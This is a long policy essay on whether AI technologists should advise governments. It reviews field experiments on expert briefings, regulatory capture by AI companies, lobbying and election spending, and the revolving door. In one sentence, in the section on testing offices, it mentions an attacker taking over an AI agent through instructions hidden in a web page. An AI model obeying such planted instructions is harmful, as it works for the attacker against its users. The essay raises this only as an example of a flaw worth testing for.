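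Anyone who takes Segerie's advice to work inside government may find the timing difficult. In December 2025 the US centre's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, AI researchers and biosecurity experts to get in touch. By September 30, 2026 none of the centre's six teams was hiring. One team still took researchers through a National Academies programme, but employees must be US citizens. An outside technologist might do better to work on a joint project like DualChem or try a fellowship.

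Insiders and outsiders also tend to disagree about safety. Insiders usually favor adding layers of protection, such as tests, audits and incident reports, even if each one is imperfect. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous model in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one in 125. But if the same skill lets a model get past every layer, the three together could still miss one in five. Outsiders fear something like the second case, so another safeguard in an official document doesn't impress them much.

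Segerie expects rules to fail more independently than technical safeguards do. A political fight might block an audit without affecting liability law. But he concedes that rules partly rely on working technical safeguards. The value of his small victories therefore depends on how much another layer would catch, which advisers can't learn by improving their relationships with officials.

### Who corrects a private adviser?

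A reader who works closely with French policy circles replied that there is no mechanism for correcting private advice. Errors in a newspaper article can be pointed out in public, but someone who writes a mistaken private memo may never hear about it, because the official just stops calling. The same reader noted that because so few officials are involved, one bad adviser could ruin other advisers' access without their knowing why.

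Segerie's argument makes this worry more serious because it relies on the officials being few and connected. He replied that CeSIA takes advice from people with more political experience, which helps, but those people may share CeSIA's assumptions. Advisers could also publish their memos after a delay, or show the technical parts to a critic before sending them. Either step would make private advice slightly less convenient, but an adviser who is confident about a technical claim shouldn't mind having it checked.

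Credit is equally hard to check. Segerie's essay opens with a list of important outcomes that he attributes to private work, and the same reader doubted that CeSIA had caused the ones for which Segerie gave it partial credit. Segerie then added a note that CeSIA was not present for the vast majority of that work. He claims specific credit only for things that outsiders can check or soon will be able to, such as the changes to the Hiroshima questions. A colleague suggested that public pressure may have created the openings that insiders used. Segerie partly agrees, but says someone still had to act on them.

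He measures CeSIA's success mainly by how often official documents that will change policy cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite ideas they already find acceptable, so an adviser who gets many citations may have adapted to the government instead of changing it. Suppose two advisers each make ten proposals. The government adopts eight of the first adviser's, all of which officials were already planning, and one of the second's, which nobody had considered. The first adviser would look far more successful by this measure but might have achieved nothing.

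Private advisers also have an incentive not to cause trouble. The reader from French policy circles argued that someone who wants to remain a trusted adviser will avoid unwelcome subjects, and could end up slowing action down. Segerie acknowledges the danger of sycophancy and says advisers must at some point explain what they really believe. But his method doesn't specify when, and there will usually be a reason to wait until the relationship is stronger. The reader would still advise privately, but explain the reasoning openly from the start, so that trust depends on being right and clear rather than politically useful. That seems a better rule, at least for technologists, whose main asset is knowing things that officials don't.

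Segerie admits that access also depends on who holds office and may vanish after an election, whereas public pressure and support in a legislature last longer. Access can change without an election too, as it did in Washington in 2026. By late June, Axios (2026) was calling David Sacks Trump's "former" AI czar. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. An adviser who had spent a year getting to know Sacks would have had to build a relationship with someone else.

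Segerie concedes that if the United States refuses to cooperate through 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait. A reader suggested that he might need a more flexible strategy. His main answer is that people with access to the White House should use it. For the many people without that access, working with the public or at the state level looks like a reasonable hedge.

### Can one office serve companies and check them?

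A company and a testing office often want the same thing. If an attacker can take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page, for example, the developer would want to know before its customers do. An office that companies trust will see more models and hear about problems earlier, and may get a flaw fixed with a phone call, without needing to threaten a fine.

Their interests conflict when a finding would delay a release or embarrass the company. The US centre needs the developer's permission to see its next model, so it has a reason to be gentle, even if its scientists are entirely honest. It has no such reason to go easy on DeepSeek or Z.ai, whose models anyone can download. The White House prefers cooperation to regulation, as Robles makes clear in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), so it has little reason to push the centre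 to be tougher.

The United States has faced a similar problem before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator. But a separate regulator may lose some of the technical knowledge and informal contact that come with helping an industry. Trump's June order moved some decisions away from the US centre, but it didn't create a regulator. The NSA can decide that a model is dangerous enough to count as a covered model, but the developer can still decline to share it.

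The centre could remain a helpful partner for finding and fixing flaws if some other body had the power to demand a test. The EU is closer to this, although its AI Office has also had two roles. It ran the process in which independent experts wrote the code of practice, with companies taking part, and it now has to enforce the law behind the code. Even without new powers, the US centre could publish the date of each test, whether it took place before release, and whether the developer fixed any serious problem the testers found. That needn't reveal a weapons recipe or a trade secret, and it would let outsiders see whether the centre's 40-plus evaluations had made any difference.

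## Does expert information change what lawmakers and regulators do?

Government tests of AI models, fact sheets, private memos and engineers' testimony are useful only if someone acts on them. Political scientists have tested whether telling officials something they didn't know changes what they do. If it does, technologists' knowledge may be what policymaking lacks; otherwise, there is a stronger case for advocates who blame a lack of political will.

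The most informative studies are field experiments, in which researchers give information to randomly chosen officials and compare them with the rest. Without random selection, the officials who get a briefing tend to be those who were already interested. Most of these experiments took place in American state legislatures, and hardly any concerned AI.

### Getting attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran an experiment on AI policy itself. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021 and randomly assigned each office a message. Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others got factual information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group got only a description of the think tank. The story and the factual message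 each came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics and social effects.

The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, and registrations and attendance for a webinar on AI that December. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the plain description, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers conclude that stories work just as well as expert information. The two themes also did equally well.

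These are relative increases, so the absolute effect could be small. If 50 offices in every 1,000 would have responded to the plain description, a 28% increase means 14 more. The experiment measured only clicks and webinar attendance, not whether anyone changed their mind, sponsored a bill or voted differently.

Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. Email also has a limited reach. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI that December, and 129 offices took part.

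A good story worked as well as the facts, which is awkward for technologists. Anyone with a decent example can start a conversation about AI, so technologists have to show the value of their technical knowledge later in the process.

### Changing beliefs and public statements

Officials seem to believe experts, at least when the experts agree. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021, *American Political Science Review*) describes a national survey that gave local and state policymakers established findings on three policy debates. Their beliefs and preferences moved towards the evidence, whether it suited Republicans or Democrats. But respondents did not have to act on their answers, and they may have guessed what the researcher hoped to see.

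Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, gave 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and let them trade some for the results of a study of early childhood programmes. The officials were willing to give up tickets worth roughly $36 on average, and those who saw the results moved their own estimates towards them. Officials gave up more tickets for large studies and gave those studies more weight. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

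Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, looked at what legislators wrote in public. Their programme, SCOPE, helped academics write short fact sheets on subjects that legislative staff had asked about, then emailed them to offices under the academics' names. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 3,034 state legislative offices with members on health committees were due to receive up to 75 emails each, while 1,016 others received none. Legislators in the first group wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID that contained research language, such as "data shows".

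This came to about a quarter of a post per legislator over 16 months. Posts using the language of data and statistics rose by 67%, while posts about producing new research fell by 69%, perhaps because offices felt that enough research already existed. (The abstract gives the fall as 31%, which appears to be a misreading of a ratio of 0.31.) The researchers counted key phrases and didn't check whether the posts were accurate, or whether legislators were using research to defend what they already thought. The emails also prompted an average of two substantial exchanges per mailing, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify, and these may have mattered more than the posts.

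### Winning support for bills

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment closer to lawmaking. In 2015, as a doctoral student, Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus in a Southern state legislature. He prepared one-page reports on 16 veterans' bills, explaining the problem, the cost and how the law would change. He then briefed each of 76 legislators on four of the bills, picked at random, and told them that the caucus hadn't endorsed any of the bills.

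Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) describes this as one cosponsor gained for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill. Because each meeting covered four bills, the briefings gained about one signature for every five meetings.

Zelizer (2018) reports in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* that legislators briefed on a drafting error in a bill were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. The error was serious enough to provoke opposition from powerful lobbyists. This is only one bill, but engineers could do something similar for AI law by pointing out that a required test doesn't exist or that a definition covers the wrong models.

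The information also spread between legislators who shared an office. When Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he found that briefing one of them also affected the other, and that this indirect effect was about 60% as large as the effect of a direct briefing. Legislators who got the information both ways became more supportive than the separate effects would predict, which somewhat supports Segerie's view that repetition is worthwhile. Christian Fong told the Niskanen Center that something similar happens in Congress. After a member joins a committee in mid-session, colleagues who usually cosponsor that member's bills vote with the member about four more times a session.

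These were unusually easy bills, however. No veterans' group had a registered lobbyist in the state, and only one of the six bills that reached the House floor received any votes against it. Cosponsorship also didn't guarantee enactment. A bill that would have helped students training as military officers keep a state scholarship for longer failed, probably because of its cost.

Briefings also mainly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, so the two sides ended up further apart. This result is less encouraging than Lee's survey, perhaps because signing publicly has political consequences that answering a survey doesn't.

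### The same facts from a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four similar experiments conducted with three lobbyists. The table shows how often legislators publicly supported what the lobbyist wanted.

| Experiment | What counted as support | Without the briefing | Briefed by lobbyist | Briefed by staffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016: citizen advocate | Cosponsoring a veterans' bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
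| North, 2016: college lobbyist | Tweeting support for a budget item | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| North, 2017: same lobbyist | Tweeting support for a budget item | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| North, 2018: trade association president | Tweeting support for student aid | 0% | 0% | – |

In the Southern experiment, the advocate was a disabled veteran who had good relationships in the legislature. He and a caucus staffer gave the same information in face-to-face meetings with different legislators. The staffer won far more support, though his set of bills was, by chance, more popular. Adjusting for this reduces the staffer's effect from about 10 percentage points to four. The advocate had no detectable effect.

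In the first two Northern experiments, every legislator got an email asking for a tweet, and some also got a page of research on the programme. Adding the research made no detectable difference.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. This is plausible, but comparing one advocate with one staffer can't establish it, because the result might reflect other differences between the two people. The staffer had given the previous year's briefings, so he was evidently Zelizer himself, who knew the work well.

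The advocate's result also depends on only 24 legislators and four bills each. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts his effect between −10 and +4 points, so he may have been about as persuasive as the staffer. Tweets are also a poor measure of help with a budget. Legislators tweeted their support only about 21 times in the first two Northern experiments combined, and the lobbyist could have won support that they didn't tweet and nobody counted.

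Other experiments that Camp and colleagues review suggest that the setting matters. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that taking legislators' staff to dinner to lobby them raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but lobbying staff in the capitol building did not.

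### Knowledge or connections?

Clients who hire lobbyists seem to value connections more than knowledge. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied former congressional aides who had become lobbyists. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator generated 24% less revenue. They knew as much about policy as before but had lost an important contact.

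Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi addressed this question in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), using federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008. When politicians changed committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to switch issues too, which a pure specialist would have no reason to do. Lobbyists with issue expertise earned a premium, but those with many political connections earned a considerably larger one.

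Pay reflects what clients think they are buying, which may differ from what changes the law. Expertise and personal connections may also work together. A legislator with little time to check a technical claim will more readily believe someone she knows, which could be why a caucus staffer got results with a one-page report. If so, spending a year in a legislative office earns an engineer trust that better fact sheets can't provide.

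### Changing an actual policy

The best evidence that information can change a decision comes from Brazil. In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited about half of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute presentation of research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended.

Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their towns sent such letters. About 32% of towns in the comparison group did. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points, but being invited raised it by only about four points because most invited mayors did not attend.

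The conditions were favourable. Mayors have considerable power over local policy, the letters were cheap and simple, and the mayors trusted the national confederation of municipalities whose convention hosted the session. The researchers acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well as the evidence did, or that some mayors may have acted simply because they learned that such letters existed. Either possibility would support Green-Lowe's argument that officials often need to hear what is already known more than they need new research.

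### Regulators and public comments

An American agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite written comments and consider them before finalizing the rule. Engineers can contribute by submitting comments, but because courts can review whether the agency considered them, agencies also have a reason to mention comments they don't intend to follow.

*Hearing, Not Heeding* (Alexander Love, 2026) examined whether agencies changed their rules in response to the comments they cited, using 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping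 control of the policy.

Citations are therefore a poor measure of influence, though some advisers, including CeSIA, measure their success by them. But Love's figure doesn't mean that comments are useless. About a third of the citations accompanied a change, although the agency might have made some of those changes anyway. A comment could also succeed by persuading the agency to keep its original proposal.

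Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, divided proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and used language models to match them with comments. They found 12,243 obligations. The EPA revised 69% of those that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

The difference may not be evidence of influence. Within the same rule, it was smaller and statistically inconclusive, so people may comment more on rules that the agency was going to revise heavily anyway. Most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed.

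Missing comments could partly explain that last result. More than half of comments to the EPA arrive only as attached files, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 of these for the rules they studied. Organisations often submit comments as attachments, so detailed technical comments are probably overrepresented among the missing ones.

Other studies suggest that the type and quality of a comment matter. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues people raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded less often. Kinnard (2026) studied letters from members of Congress to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments, but not especially to those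 from committee chairs or the majority party. Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations, so Love's finding is a reason for caution here too.

Clarifications can matter a lot in AI policy. For example, whether abandoned training runs count towards a computing threshold could determine which companies have to comply. An engineer who spots this ambiguity can request an important change as a clarification, which agencies tend to accept.

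### How far do these findings apply to AI?

Getting officials' attention is fairly easy, and facts do it no better than stories. Their beliefs can change when experts agree, but their decisions are harder to change. The clearest successes involved cheap or popular proposals and a messenger from an organisation the officials trusted. AI policy only sometimes meets these conditions.

Expert information probably met these conditions more often a few years ago. Jacobson and colleagues combined their survey with case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. The parties hadn't yet settled on positions, and nonpartisan experts, especially academics, helped keep support from both. Since then, lobbying has become more coordinated and tougher proposals have divided legislators. The researchers chose only laws that passed, so they may overstate how well early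 cooperation worked, but the lobbying over SB 53 fits the trend they describe. The email experiment also dates from that earlier period, about a year before ChatGPT was released.

The biggest difference between these experiments and AI policymaking is probably that AI policymakers hear from rival experts. Nobody represented the other side in Zelizer's briefings, but a legislator considering mandatory audits will hear from companies with their own engineers. None of these experiments tested what lawmakers do when experts give them conflicting advice. Lee's policymakers were responding to established findings, whereas AI researchers still disagree on basic questions, such as what the bioweapons evidence shows.

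Technologists will therefore probably have more influence when they correct a definition or tell an office about a gap in whistleblower law than when they explain the technology to lawmakers who oppose regulation for other reasons. They are also likely to have more influence as staff or familiar advisers than as strangers sending fact sheets, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears from the experiments.

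Direct evidence on AI may take a while. Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether comments influenced the results of 40 federal AI consultations, because many haven't led to regulation. A legislature could learn more quickly by repeating Zelizer's experiment with AI bills. A technologist on its staff would choose at random which bills to brief each member on, then compare the amendments and votes, as well as cosponsorships, of members who were briefed on a bill with those of members who weren't. TechCongress and Horizon already place people who could do this.

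## Does involving AI builders tilt policy toward their employers?

Technologists probably have the most influence as staff or as advisers policymakers already know, but many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Some critics would therefore limit builders to answering technical questions and leave the choice of rules to people with other kinds of expertise and no stake in the industry.

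### The case for distance

Part of the concern about involving AI builders applies regardless of who employs them. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) argues that officials defer to technologists on questions that aren't technical. Mittelsteadt is a computer scientist who works at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He points out that understanding how a model works gives someone no special authority on how it will affect wages, copyright or schools. Yet 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

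Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress created in 2020 to study a shared computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. In their 104-page report, they explained in detail how to run the resource but spent only two paragraphs on the underlying question of whether the cost of computing stops people outside the biggest companies from innovating, which is where an economist might have started. Mittelsteadt says market research suggests that computing usually isn't a substantial barrier, so the task force may have designed a solution to a problem that hardly exists.

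One report is weak evidence of a general failing, and Mittelsteadt doesn't call the task force a failure. He also accepts that government needs more engineers. His argument is about blind spots, which a professor can have as easily as a company employee, and he proposes adding economists, lawyers and other specialists.

The case for distance is much stronger when an engineer's employer stands to gain or lose money from the policy. She can mislead an official without lying, by sincerely recommending the tests her team already runs and dismissing as impractical the ones it has never tried. An official with no engineers of his own can't tell whether her advice reflects a fact about AI or one company's habits. If he also trusts her on matters outside engineering, the company has in effect helped to write its own rules, possibly without either of them noticing.

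### What counts as regulatory capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler set out the classic theory that established companies use regulation to keep new competitors out. Later scholars also worried about rules that are too weak or that nobody enforces.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. If a company persuades a legislator to correct an unworkable definition, this isn't capture, because the public gains. A bad law isn't capture either if the legislature wrote it without any help from industry.

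California's SB 53 shows how hard the first condition can be to judge. The bill lost its independent audits and most of its maximum penalty to meet opponents' concerns. Industry's influence is fairly clear, but whether the public lost out depends on what the audits would have caught and whether Governor Newsom would have signed a bill that included them. Someone who expects he would have vetoed it can reasonably call the amendment a good compromise. People also disagree about what AI rules are for. Wei and colleagues heard 14 different goals from their interviewees.

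The second condition is easier to investigate, and Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms through which industry can influence policy.

| Group | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | A company repeatedly stalls a standards committee |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; revolving door | A company hires a legislator's chief of staff |
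| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | A company tells a regulator about its product's benefits and leaves out the risks |
| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | An official adopts a witness's views because she is a famous expert |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture; private regulator capture; public relations; media capture | A company funds a researcher whose work reaches policymakers |

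The first four groups act on policymakers directly. Indirect capture works through people and institutions that policymakers listen to. Company engineers matter most for information capture and cultural capture, because they know things officials don't and their expertise makes them easy to believe.

### What people close to policy reported

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024, mostly with academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, plus one current and one former congressional staffer. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine.

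Agenda-setting means getting officials to think about a problem in terms that suit the industry. One interviewee said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have far more data than their critics, and compared challenging them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Groups without engineers then have little to say, even if the real question is how much risk the public should bear. Interviewees also expected companies' voluntary safety policies to become the template for regulation, which has happened to some extent with the safety frameworks in SB 53. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a voluntary practice can still be a good model for a law.

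Information management includes withholding facts, as when OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Academic capture often works through money and computing power, which researchers need and companies have. One interviewee recalled talking with a group at an AI ethics conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. When the interviewee asked, a large percentage said they had been affiliated with DeepMind at some point.

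An interviewee said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Companies have helped pay for some technical posts in government, so this effect could reflect industry capture, but it could also come from engineers stopping bad ideas. Wei and colleagues note that more moderate rules are sometimes better.

The interviews show what people believed was happening, but do not establish that any mechanism changed a law. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They also showed interviewees a table of mechanisms before asking which mattered, and this probably prompted some of the answers. Even so, most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed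 companies using regulation against competitors, the danger in Stigler's theory.

### Who gets heard

Records of hearings and meetings give a less subjective picture of access. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, then looked for recurring assumptions in 15 hours of testimony.

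Leach found three assumptions that company witnesses promoted at Senate hearings and senators repeated. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet help cure cancer, though he hoped later ones would. At the next hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. The second assumption is that nobody can stop AI's development, and the third is that American companies' success protects American values against China. Leach argues that together these assumptions make strict regulation seem futile or unpatriotic before anyone has debated it.

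Blumenthal's remark fits her account well, but other examples don't. William Dally of Nvidia said at the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first, so he didn't get it from Dally's testimony. Some senators may have shared the companies' assumptions before the hearings.

Leach also overstates industry's share of the witnesses. She describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives but reports elsewhere that 21 people testified, which would make the ten slightly less than half. The ten also appear to include Yoshua Bengio, an academic she classes as partly industry. He had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

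Mittelsteadt worries about some of the same testimony, but he sees technologists steering governments towards rules he distrusts, while Leach sees them steering governments away from strong rules. After Altman proposed licences for powerful models at the first hearing, Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study the idea. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government started to emphasise AI's risks after he met company leaders. Strict licensing could also suit a large developer by keeping out smaller ones, so officials can't tell from a company's position on regulation alone whether its advice is self-serving.

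Access was more lopsided in Brussels. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. The EU was negotiating its AI Act that year, and interviewees described attempts to weaken it by raising the computing threshold for advanced models and widening an exemption for open-source ones. The Act still gave the Commission real enforcement powers, so companies evidently did not avoid binding rules despite having most of the meetings, though they may have made the rules weaker.

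### What businesses tell regulators in writing

If companies were using their technical knowledge to overwhelm regulators, their written comments would be an obvious place to do it. Tran and colleagues examined this possibility in a study of 40 federal AI consultations. They excluded short comments and mass mailings, then used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 submissions.

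Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

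Trade associations complicate this result, since many of them speak for the same companies. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing informally and associations making the legal case.

Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns using two roles described by the science policy scholar Roger Pielke. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice, while an honest broker presents a range of evidence and leaves officials with more options. They see businesses as issue advocates because businesses rely heavily on their own experience and standing, and civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources.

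The data don't fully support the second label. A campaign group could cite 50 sources of every kind, all in support of the same ban. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies the comments favoured, and they acknowledge that their measures don't directly show which role a commenter played. Their figures on self-citation also don't divide neatly between the two roles. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

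A short list of sources may also mean either that a company has little evidence or that it is keeping its best evidence to itself. A developer that has run hundreds of private tests could submit a comment with three links to its own website, and this study would count it as supplying little information. So the results are evidence against capture by information overload, but they provide little evidence about information management or what companies say in private meetings. They also don't measure influence, and some earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, whatever they cited.

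### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That is nearly five times what the Center for AI Policy needed for a year. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

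Older technology companies still spend more individually. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, close to their usual amounts. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to *Financial Times* figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

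In 2023, industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI. Lobbyist numbers give an idea of how many conversations with policymakers each side can pay for. They don't show what the lobbyists asked for, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight.

Election spending was larger still. During the 2026 elections, super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited amounts but can't coordinate with candidates) spent $79 million of AI money on races for 68 congressional seats. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its main donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing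 from Anthropic, though Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st District, House | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
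| Florida's 25th District, House | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Neither network got much for its money in close contests. Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, did lose his New York primary, the networks' costliest fight, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Public hostility probably limited what the money could buy. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres influenced key races, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

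These defeats may understate the money's influence, because most of the general election spending went to other races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how this strategy worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Money spent on a certain winner can earn the gratitude of someone who will vote on AI bills, even though it doesn't change who sits in Congress.

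Most of this influence has little to do with engineers advising officials. Investors and executives gave the largest sums, and companies can hire lobbyists who have never trained a model. Keeping builders out of policy discussions would not stop that spending or lobbying.

### The revolving door

When officials leave for industry, they take their contacts and inside knowledge. Former Senate aides' lobbying revenue fell after their senators left office, which suggests that the contacts are valuable. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon.

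Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. After helping to found the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had joined Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Both examples suggest why a company would want to hire an official, though neither proves that an official did anyone a favour while in office.

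Interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door already mattered. Several expected it to matter more once AI rules were in force, since companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. Officials hoping for those jobs could go easy on future employers, or could be tempted to write complicated rules that only they can explain.

Moves from AI developers into government are harder to judge. An engineer who joins a government testing team brings skills the team badly needs, but she may also keep her former colleagues' assumptions and own shares in the company. The shares are easier to deal with because she can sell them.

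### Regulators need what companies know

Wei and colleagues, who study regulatory capture, call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise. For example, only a developer knows how its unreleased model behaved during training. A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They mixed points that suited their employer with helpful information that an office would have missed by refusing to meet them.

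Companies also disagree with one another, which gives officials a way to check what they hear. Anthropic supported SB 53 while trade groups opposed it, and the two election networks backed opposing candidates in Florida. If one developer calls a test impossible, a rival that already runs it has good reason to correct the claim. This check fails when all the companies share an interest or an assumption. Leach's example is the belief that nobody can slow AI's development.

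However, support for regulation doesn't prove that a company is acting in the public interest. Some interviewees believed that companies could sincerely want to protect the public. Others suspected that large companies back rules that codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits both explanations, because the company had already published a safety framework when it backed the bill. A company's position on a duty it doesn't yet meet would reveal more about its motives. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

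The evidence gives good reason to worry about unequal access, but only weak reason to exclude technologists. An official who refuses to hear from engineers will still hear from lobbyists, and will be less able to question them. The conflict of interest also varies among technologists. A government engineer with no shares in an AI developer and no job offer from it has much less reason to favour it than its employees do.

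### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders can see who met, paid or hired whom | The influence can continue in plain sight |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Officials can't rule on companies that pay them or are about to | Strict rules may deter people with scarce skills |
| Independent funding | Academics and auditors can criticise companies without losing their income | Other donors have agendas too |
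| Public technical capacity | Officials can check companies' claims | It takes years and costs a lot |

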